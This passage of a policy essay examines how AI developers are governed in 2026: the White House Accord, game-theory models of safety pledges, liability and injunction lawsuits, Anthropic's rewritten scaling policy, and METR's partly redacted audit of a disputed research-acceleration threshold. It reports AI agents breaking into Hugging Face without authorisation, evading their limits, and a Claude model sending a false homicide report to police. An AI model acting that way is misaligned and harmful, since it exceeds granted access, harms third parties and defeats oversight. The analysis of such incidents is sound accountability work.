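Their other main argument is that adoption takes time. Someone has to turn a new method into a product, and then organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories around them. Slow adoption gives people time to notice mistakes, and hospitals and power companies have strong reasons to adopt new methods more slowly than most.

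The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gave this view some support in February. It found that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, though they were improving at some of them, such as working autonomously. Experts disagreed about how likely a loss of control was.

Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That doesn't contradict the February finding, since the report defines loss of control as having no clear way to regain it. The break-in is a bigger problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, because nobody gave the agents access to Hugging Face, so the agents turned capability into power without permission. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) lists stranger cases, including a Claude model that sent a false homicide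 report to the Philadelphia police.

Still, ordinary institutions dealt with what followed. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, said the logs showed the systems following instructions rather than acting on their own. If so, this was a familiar kind of corporate failure. That is only partly reassuring, because an agent that attacks a stranger's computers to pass a test may also be following instructions.

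Slow adoption offers the least protection inside AI companies. A hospital may take ten years to adopt a model that the company that built it starts using the day training ends. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. People who want to advance in stages worry most about this internal use.

In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written with members of the AI Futures Project, Narayanan and Kapoor have since conceded that a strong form of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that really could do what people can, would not be a normal technology if built and deployed soon. They also agreed that governments should watch for a secret burst of AI self-improvement. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether such a system is close. On that question, METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed counts against them, but AI's poor results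 on messy real work support them.

### The White House Accord

Others would rely on self-policing even if AI turns out to be less normal than that. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft, which also trains its own models, is not among them.

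The Accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls would monitor each model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team would check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor would assess whether the controls work.
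4. An independent committee of the company's board would receive reports from all of them and make sure that the company acts on the findings.

The Accord's design is sensible and resembles the way banks organise their risk controls. But Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and its text says only that turning the measures into law may make sense over time.

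One argument for relying on existing law and company self-control is that the companies know their models better than any inspector. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball writes that Trump told reporters it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said technical progress had made an earlier House report on AI principles and legislation obsolete, and the same could happen to a statute. Ferguson worries that established companies will use safety rules as a "moat" against competitors.

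In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford adds that legislators can learn from voluntary practice which rules work before making them compulsory. Airlines, for instance, adopted many safety standards before the government did. He contrasts this with American environmental reviews, which sometimes take more than four years and have delayed clean energy projects that environmentalists want. But he also notes that aviation had decades to learn from accidents, and he thinks AI may be moving too fast for that.

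The Accord originally had no deadlines, but CNA reports that on 3 December the companies and Trump's AI task force agreed on some. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. The companies must also draft cybersecurity and biosecurity plans by then, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for the controls, and each "will aim to have" its board committee meet to review compliance.

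An outsider can easily check most of these milestones, such as whether a company has an auditor. But none of them determines what happens if the auditor judges a model unsafe. The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so at first they may have little to audit against. Each company also hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient.

### When pledges work

Competing companies have an obvious reason to break a promise that slows them down. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses game theory to work out when companies would keep such a promise.

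In their model, two companies race through W steps of development towards a large prize, B. A safe company pays a small cost at each step and moves at speed 1. A reckless company skips the precautions and moves at a higher speed, s, but has a probability d of a disaster that wipes out its gains. If the prize is much larger than the costs and profits along the way, each company's expected gain per step, in units of B/W, is approximately:

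| | Rival is safe | Rival is reckless |
|---|---|---|
| Company is safe | 1/2 | 0 |
| Company is reckless | (1 − d) × s | (1 − d) × s / 2 |

Suppose a reckless company moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one but has a 60% chance of disaster. If its rival is safe, a company earns 0.6 by being reckless and 0.5 by being safe. If its rival is reckless, it earns 0.3 by being reckless and nothing by being safe. So both companies choose to be reckless and earn 0.3 each, although they would earn 0.5 each if both were safe.

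The outcome depends on the risk, d. Two safe companies do better than two reckless ones if 1/2 is greater than (1 − d) × s / 2, which means d is above 1 − 1/s. Companies in the model copy whichever strategy succeeds, so safety spreads without help only if it does better on average against both kinds of rival, which requires d to be above 1 − 1/(3s). When s is 1.5, these limits are about 33% and 78%. If d is between them, both companies would gain from safety but drift into recklessness. If d is below 33%, both are better off taking the risk, so a regulator who punished all recklessness would block useful innovation. This is the over-regulation in the paper's title, and it is a real argument for voluntary pledges.

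Han and colleagues then let the companies pledge to be safe before the race. The pledge holds only if both make it, and a company that makes it and then cheats is slowed down as a punishment. A company that openly refuses to pledge can be reckless without being punished. At low risk, companies that refuse do best. In part of the middle range of risk, companies that pledge, keep their word and punish cheats do best. They take precautions only when their rival has pledged too, so a reckless company can't take advantage of their caution.

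These pledges work because companies that break them are punished severely. In one set of simulations, punishment cut a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half the speed of an honest company. When punishing a cheat slowed the punisher by the same amount, some companies began to make the pledge and break it. Han and colleagues conclude that voluntary commitments are effective only if competitors or an institution enforce them.

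The Accord sets no penalty for companies that break their pledge. Competitors would also find it hard to impose one, because companies that jointly slow down a rival may be breaking antitrust law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that even the signatories' promise to meet regularly and set standards may raise antitrust concerns, and that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

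The model also makes pledges look more effective than they would be in reality. In the model, a disaster wipes out the reckless company's winnings and hurts nobody else. If a superintelligence could harm everyone, a risk worth taking for both companies could be terrible for the public, and it would no longer be acceptable to let companies opt out. When more companies join the race, the range in which safety wins without help disappears. The model also assumes that someone notices the cheating. How well AI companies have kept their past promises is a separate question that requires evidence about the companies themselves.

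### How a promise acquires legal force

General law could supply some of the missing punishment, because a company that makes a promise voluntarily can still be liable for breaking it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. For example, the FTC accused Facebook of deceiving users by telling them they could keep their information private. Facebook settled in 2012 by accepting an order to stop, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for breaking that order. The FTC can rarely fine a company for a first deception, so it usually has to get an order first and then seek a penalty if the company breaks it.

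States have similar laws. Eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging that it advertised ChatGPT as safe even though its design seriously endangered children and other vulnerable people, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026).

Consumer law fits a chatbot better than a superintelligence. A parent may well choose a chatbot because the company calls it safe, but few customers choose one because of how the company tests its unreleased models. The law also punishes false statements, so a company can reduce its risk by saying less. For example, it can replace a checkable claim such as "we test every model for six weeks before using it" with "we take safety seriously," which is almost impossible to disprove.

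The FTC is now investigating whether AI companies broke this law. It began investigating in the summer of 2026, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports, and made the investigation public on 30 September. Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency wants marketing materials and records of safety incidents, which would let its lawyers compare what the companies told the public with what they knew. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The investigation is not an accusation against either company, and by early November the FTC had taken no formal action against them.

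A promise can also matter after an accident, when a court in a negligence case decides whether the company took reasonable care. Wildeford explains that courts often judge this by what similar companies do. If all six signatories hire outside auditors, a lawyer can ask why a seventh company didn't. But common practice doesn't settle the question. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for cargo lost in a storm because the boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugboat owners supplied radios then, but the court said a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution. AI companies therefore can't protect themselves from lawsuits by agreeing on a low standard.

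Investors can also enforce a promise. Anthropic published its application for a stock market listing in late October and was aiming to list in November, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*. A company that sells shares to the public must describe its business and risks in a prospectus. If the prospectus contains an important false statement, buyers who lose money can sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Suits over most later statements require proof of intent or recklessness.

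This gives a public company's lawyers a good reason to read its safety claims carefully. But it protects people who lose money on the shares, and a company can satisfy it by admitting the danger. Anthropic's prospectus warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and says that its models' autonomy could increase the potential for harm. If that harm occurs, the warning will help Anthropic defend itself against claims from shareholders, but it won't help the victims.

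The administration is relying on existing law while it works out how far that law reaches. Baker Botts reports that Trump's task force, which Ferguson helps to lead, is considering whether and how liability laws apply to AI companies. The task force's report on AI's risks and opportunities is due around the beginning of February 2027.

### Asking a judge to stop development

Besides awarding money, courts can issue injunctions, which order a company to do something or stop doing it, and judges can punish a company that disobeys. In principle, existing law can therefore be used to make a company stop a harmful activity.

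Four nonprofits are trying to use existing law against AI companies. On 12 November 2026, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that the nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. The Alliance's head had asked for "a more measured approach" than the Sanders and Casar bill, so the group's views seem to have hardened, unless it considers a court order more measured than the bill's penalty of 20 years in prison.

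The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair competition. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) explains that they accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that harms a community's health or comfort, such as polluting a river. They cite recent break-ins by AI models and warnings from Amodei and Musk that AI could destroy civilisation. A chief executive who publicly describes the danger to ask for regulation may be helping people who want to sue his company.

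The suit is at an early stage and will be hard for the nonprofits to win. Private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property themselves. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat, an argument that California's highest court has accepted in some circumstances. They would then have to persuade a judge to halt the work of five of the world's most valuable companies over a harm that mostly hasn't happened yet. Higher courts would almost certainly review such an order.

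Governments are asking for narrower orders. Florida wants a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and its request was still pending in mid-November. The eight states want a court to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. A court that granted this would have to decide what counts as aligned without the expertise of a specialised agency.

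These lawsuits also weaken the claim that existing law avoids the burdens of regulation. Congress could write one rule for the whole country, but if judges in several states each decide how OpenAI may train its models, the company could face conflicting orders based on statutes that legislators wrote to address false advertising and polluted rivers.

### A loss larger than the company

A company's assets limit the damages it can pay, just as they limit fines, and this limit matters most in a catastrophe. The economist Steven Shavell analysed its effect in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company that weighs the cost of a precaution against the damages it might owe will ignore any harm beyond its own assets.

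Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is developing a model with a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion of damage, and a precaution would halve that chance. The precaution is worth

0.005 × $20 trillion = $100 billion

to society. But the company can lose only the $1 trillion it has, so to the company the precaution is worth

0.005 × $1 trillion = $5 billion.

If the precaution costs $20 billion, a company that cares only about money will skip it, even if the courts work perfectly. These numbers are invented, but the scale is realistic. Anthropic was reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. At $10 million per death, somewhat less than the figure American regulators use to value safety measures, $2 trillion would cover damages for 200,000 deaths. Most of that value would also vanish on the day of the disaster, because it consists of investors' hopes for future profit.

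In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes using lawsuits over smaller harms to make companies pay for catastrophic risks. If an AI system causes modest harm in a way that could easily have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages, an award beyond compensation, to reflect the larger risk the company took. Weil would also hold developers liable for some harms without proof of fault and require them to carry insurance.

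In a simple version, the right award is

D = (P × U) / q

where U is the catastrophic harm that nobody could pay for, P is its probability, and q is the probability that a near miss leads to a judgment. If a model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $20 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $2 billion. With a 5% chance of a near miss that ends in a judgment, the award should be $40 billion. A company worth $1 trillion could pay that, and the prospect would give it a strong reason to be careful.

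But if the chance of catastrophe is 1%, the same formula gives $4 trillion, and the company again cannot pay. Weil's remedy greatly extends what liability can do, but it fails when a very large risk comes with few near misses.

American law would also have to change. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional. If a break-in like the one at Hugging Face cost $10 million to repair, a punitive award of nine times that would be $90 million, far short of $40 billion.

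Someone would also have to tell the jury how close the near miss came to disaster. OpenAI already faces a class action over Hugging Face, claiming that it broke California's computer crime law. Lawyers know how to prove that the agents entered other people's computers. Estimating the chance that the same agents could have caused a catastrophe requires understanding the model, and the developer holds most of the evidence. Weil's remedy also requires a near miss to happen first, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect that no court would survive the failure that matters.

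## Whether developers keep promises that cost them

All four positions depend on companies doing something they would rather avoid. A ban would make them give up a product, and a staged plan would make them wait. Law-following AI would require them to sell a model that refuses some paying customers. Self-policing depends most on their willingness, since nobody outside the company can make them comply.

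If a developer skips promised safety tests today, the cause is an ordinary one, such as haste or fear of a rival. Any developer can spend six weeks testing a model that its engineers understand fairly well. The capability gap becomes the main obstacle only when people are seriously trying to enforce the rules, so it makes sense to look first at whether they try. If developers often break their promises, any plan that relies on voluntary restraint would fail before controlling a superintelligence became the problem. A good record would still prove little about superintelligence, because a company could keep every promise and lose control of its system anyway.

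Most promises are easy to keep, so a developer's record of keeping them can mislead. A developer that promises to describe what its model can do, for example, was probably going to advertise that anyway. The useful evidence comes from promises that a company must give up time, money or its lead to keep.

### Promises to the White House

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the Biden administration. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights from theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, and mark AI-generated audio and images so people can recognise them.

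The commitments are vague, so the researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed 75.6% of the time, and the whole team discussed the cases where they disagreed. A company got a point only if its own public documents showed it had done what the indicator required. The paper came out in 2025, but the scores describe the companies as of 31 December 2024, when the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

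The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple did worst, with four (13%). The results also varied a great deal from one promise to another:

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 100% |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% |
| Share information with governments | 12.5% |

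The 92% is flattering. Half the companies made no audio or image models, so they could pass without doing anything. The other half averaged 84%, which is still good. On the security of model weights, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (The paper gives 22.9% for this commitment in one place, but its own counts produce the 17% in its abstract.)

A company that scored zero on a commitment may still have kept it. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never agreed to publish evidence of compliance, and a company has good reason not to describe its security measures. If unpublished work had earned the companies half of the missing points, the average would be about 77%. But the scoring was generous to companies that published something. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though, as Wang and colleagues note,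 encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The pattern roughly fits the suspicion that companies keep the promises that are profitable. All 16 described their models' abilities, which the researchers attributed to market forces. Only Google and Inflection could show that they had given their trust and safety teams enough resources or authority. But the largest developers did much better than the headline figure. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies, and they include most of the companies whose promises about superintelligence would matter.

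None of the eight commitments the White House asked for required a company to delay or withhold a model, so a company could have scored 100% without falling behind a competitor. This is the study's main weakness as evidence of whether developers keep promises that put them at a disadvantage.

### Promises rewritten before they fell due

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did require that kind of sacrifice. The first version, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each higher level. In it, Anthropic said it wouldn't release a model that was too risky until the safeguards were ready. It also promised to define the fourth level by the time it reached the third, so that the next set of rules would be written before a product that needed them was finished.

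In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the policy then in force lacked the detailed tests for fourth-level warning signs that the 2023 version had promised. Anthropic answered that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It later added that the current policy did set capability thresholds for the fourth level. Anthropic's defence is partly fair, since it had replaced the promise before it fell due. But the main list of changes on its website didn't mention that the promise had been removed, and readers had to open a marked-up PDF to find out.

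A much larger change came in February 2026, when version 3.0 of the policy dropped the pledge to pause if Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says this broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He reads the new version as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time.

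The new policy still includes some commitments. Anthropic says it will publish a risk report every three to six months and keep a public roadmap of its safety work, which it will try not to make less ambitious. Senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, would each be able to veto big advances in capability. The policy also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should have to do. Mowshowitz argues that if safety requires the industry-wide measures, a company that takes only the measures it set for itself is, by its own account, not doing enough.

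In June, according to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said it would slow or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, since a halt by one company would do little except change who leads. This is the race that Han and colleagues modelled, in which a company that takes precautions against a reckless rival gains nothing. Anthropic's reasoning is sound for a company in that position, but it means that the promise to pause lapses when the race is close, which is when the public would most want somebody to pause.

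Nobody outside Anthropic had to approve the new policy. Anyone could easily compare it with the old one, but critics could only object. The change also relieved the company of a possible burden.

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had dismantled its Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophic harm. This is weaker evidence that OpenAI is retreating from its promises than a changed policy would be, because a company can give the same work to other people. It would matter most if the old team had been able to delay a release and its successors could not, but outsiders can't tell that from an organisation chart.

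Some safeguards fail without anyone deciding to abandon them. Since May 2025, Anthropic has used automatic filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for the first eleven months those filters weren't running on conversations with contractors. Anthropic disclosed this itself in its August 2026 risk report, so the policy of publishing risk reports worked even though the safeguard had not. It is hard to know how many such gaps companies have found and not disclosed.

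### Pauses that no law required

The same companies have also held back when no law required it. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In September, it stopped training and testing its most capable models after further incidents in which agents got around their limits. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its assigned scope in internal tests.

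OpenAI made all of these decisions itself. It has said that the September pause was costly, which is plausible because a developer that stops training falls behind those that continue. But most public information about what OpenAI stopped, and for how long, comes from OpenAI and the press.

The pauses are also hard to interpret as promise-keeping. A company whose agents have just attacked strangers has commercial reasons to stop, including lawsuits and angry customers, and releasing a model that ignores its limits could have cost more than shelving it. OpenAI might have done the same without any safety policy. Shelving a release also doesn't by itself stop employees from using the model.

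Anthropic's delay is better evidence of restraint because no accident forced it. On 30 November, Amodei said the company had delayed the start of pretraining for its latest model by at least six weeks, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that he wanted time to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident prompted the decision. He will extend the delay if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

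Amodei calls six weeks "substantial". If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, it would be giving up half its lead. The delay did no visible harm to its share price, though. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, raising $81 billion, and they rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Investors may have liked something else. But if they liked the delay, then restraint was profitable, at least that day, and the episode is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do when restraint hurts it.

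Anthropic alone decided on the delay, and it will decide whether January's progress is good enough. A large training run uses so many chips and people that an evaluator inside the company could easily see whether it had started. The evaluator could also use internal logs to check whether Anthropic observes its 14-day waiting period for new models, but the public can't check either commitment.

The delay went further than anything Anthropic had promised. In June it had said it would slow down only if its rivals did too, and in November it slowed down anyway. This reflects well on the people in charge, but it has limited value as an assurance. If the written policy doesn't predict what the company does, outsiders have to judge its character instead, and the people in charge can change.

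Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes an exchange in which Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, presented both sides of that argument. Calvin asked what kind of company Anthropic really was, and listed its deals for $500 billion of computing power, its heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and its abandoned pledge to pause. Amodei's own list included strict filtering of biological questions, the delayed release of a model called Mythos, a clash with the Department of War, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sacrificed a great deal by making these choices, though he thinks other considerations forced several of them.

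The lists are consistent. Most of what Amodei mentions lost Anthropic sales or political goodwill, while most of what Calvin mentions helps it stay at the front. A company can be willing to lose money for safety but very unwilling to fall behind its rivals, particularly if it believes the world is safer when it leads. The November delay is the clearest case so far of Anthropic giving up time, and it is too early to tell whether its rivals will use that time to overtake it.

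### What METR was allowed to see

METR's recent work at Anthropic is the most thorough outside check on any of these companies' safety claims. Four of its researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They saw test scores for unreleased models, measures of training progress, staff surveys and internal analyses, and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic turned down a few requests for information it considered too sensitive. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR was studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and that it neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. METR was therefore checking Anthropic's records, most of which Anthropic had produced itself.

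The access mattered because METR's staff changed their minds several times about what might limit further progress as they received more detailed information, according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes. Someone with only the first batch of data would have reached a different view.

METR then gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Their agreement let Anthropic remove any non-public information from the published version, and let METR disclose that Anthropic had done so and say whether its findings depended on the missing parts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that it couldn't describe some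 redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

Readers therefore know METR's conclusion and roughly where its case has gaps, but they can't check most of the case. METR said this left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Stronger formal rights didn't produce a fuller publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a lighter METR review published in October, covered a different part of the company's August report. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of that report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, but it removed nothing and prompted only minor changes. An earlier METR pilot examined the risk that AI agents might slip out of control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report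 (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. What Anthropic cut seems to have depended less on its legal rights than on the subject, because evidence about what makes research faster is worth money to competitors, whereas evidence about whether models misbehave can embarrass the company.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the danger METR was studying. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check but still thought Anthropic had made the right decision.

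His safety argument is serious. If AI research is speeding up dangerously, a document that explains how to speed it up shouldn't be on the internet. But a developer could cut the same paragraphs for commercial reasons, so outsiders can't tell which motive was behind a given cut. METR relayed Anthropic's reason without endorsing it.

As a partial comparison, OpenAI published research in November on how much AI was speeding up its own work, with richer data than the public version of METR's report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). OpenAI found only a small increase in the rate of progress. So a frontier developer can publish a good deal about this subject, but one that has found only a small speed-up has less to keep secret, and OpenAI was reporting on itself.

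### How independent the evaluators are

Anthropic has since said it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access to its offices and researchers. They are the embedded evaluators Amodei promised in September. McCandlish describes the 11-week assessment as separate from that programme. The evaluators have published too little to judge them by, so METR's earlier work is the best guide to how the arrangement might go.

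Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners. Examiners work for the government, and a bank can't send them away for asking difficult questions, whereas METR's access depends on company policy. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. A co-author of the November assessment received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and turned it down. METR disclosed this and says that its updated rules would now require the person to step aside. It has also acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, which is unsurprising in such a small field.

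None of this shows that METR went easy on Anthropic, and its record suggests that it didn't. In May, METR objected to the reasoning in Anthropic's February risk report, then published an updated review that anticipated changes to the public version of that report. Anthropic afterwards gave METR more access, which a company seeking a lenient evaluator would be unlikely to do.

The arrangement's weakness is that it depends on the two sides staying on good terms. An evaluator that loses its access can no longer find anything out, so it has a reason to save its sharpest criticism for the most important occasions. Ending the arrangement would hurt Anthropic's reputation but would not break any law. The arrangement also covers only companies that agree to it, and the least careful developer has the most reason to refuse.

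### The disputed threshold

The most revealing disagreement concerned how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. The company's August risk report covered its models up to 15 July 2026. In the public version, which Brinsa quotes, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which is the early-warning threshold in its policy.

Anthropic was less certain in the private version. According to Brinsa, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

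In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it also found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, and judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The models could have crossed the threshold while still being fairly safe, because Anthropic chose it as an early warning, to notice the danger before it was large. If they did cross it, the promised safeguards should have been due immediately.

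Anthropic's best estimate was below two, so it would be unfair to call the public sentence a lie. But the company left out a doubt it had expressed in private, and most readers would have taken "not yet" as a plain no.

The dispute is largely about who gets the benefit of the doubt. Suppose the true speed-up follows a bell curve centered on the estimate of 1.97, with a standard deviation of 0.3 (an invented figure that is probably too small). The chance that the true value exceeds two is then about 46%. A company that declares a crossing only when one is more likely than not can say that it hasn't happened. If the rule instead required 90% confidence that the company was still below the threshold, the estimate would have to be under about 1.6. Anthropic thought its own estimate erred on the high side, so it would have put the chance of a crossing below 46%, but getting that chance under 10%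 would still be hard with an estimate so close to two.

An early warning that requires better-than-even odds doesn't come very early. A law could fix this with one sentence about the burden of proof, and Anthropic could add the same sentence to its own policy now. The company currently sets the threshold, measures itself against it, and decides how to word the result. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) list an "updated threshold for automation of AI R&D" among the changes since the previous report. The update may well have been sensible, given how rough these measures are, but nobody outside the company had to agree to it.

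METR's outside review also came late, 16 weeks after the date the report covered, and by then Anthropic had trained newer and stronger models. If the company really was working at twice its old speed, it made as much progress in those 16 weeks as it would previously have made in about 32. METR worked quickly for an auditor, and it spent much of the time getting data that Anthropic already had.

McCandlish's post did not say whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. He agreed with METR that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it "hard to say exactly how much". He promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stood against its policy, along with new safety and security measures. The public could then compare the company's account with METR's, but would still lack the evidence to tell which was right.

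Congress could ask for that evidence. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and he hopes this would give lawmakers METR's full report. They could read it in confidence, so it wouldn't have to become a guide for anyone else, and unlike METR, they could change the law if they didn't like what they found.

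## Whether a weaker checker can verify a stronger system

Congress would learn a good deal from METR's full report about how fast Anthropic is moving, but little about whether its models are safe. Outside evaluators have studied the pace of progress more than safety, probably because pace is easier to study. METR (2026) also tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten business days before its September release, to judge how much the model might speed up AI research. METR did not try to assess the model's alignment.

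People can assess a model's alignment by testing how it behaves, proving that it has certain properties, or using other AI systems to help judge it. If none of these methods works on a model far more capable than its checkers, nobody will be able to enforce the rules that depend on understanding the model.

### What a clean test record rules out

Suppose a model would cause serious harm in a fraction p of the tasks people give it. It gets through one test without harm with probability 1 − p, and through n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants to be 95% confident that the true rate is below p needs a clean run so long that a model with a rate of p would have had at most a 5% chance of producing it:

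(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking natural logarithms and rearranging gives

n ≥ ln 20 / [−ln(1 − p)].

When p is small, −ln(1 − p) is almost equal to p. Since ln 20 is about 3,

n ≈ 3 / p.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that the model performs 100 million tasks a day.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Failures at that rate in real use |
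|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 million a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 a day |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 100 a day |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | one every ten days |

If the model fails once during the tests, the required number of tests rises to about 4.7/p. If the developer then retrains the model to fix the fault, the count, strictly speaking, restarts from zero, because the new model has no test record.

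Three million tests are feasible for software, which can run many at once. In June 2026, OpenAI tried to predict how a model would behave after release by simulating its use. *The perilous state of frontier AI* reports that the simulation used about 1.3 million conversations and couldn't estimate the frequency of behaviours that occur less than about once in 200,000 messages. That is a lot of testing for ordinary faults, but in a service that handles 100 million messages a day, a behaviour that occurs once in 200,000 messages would happen 500 times a day.

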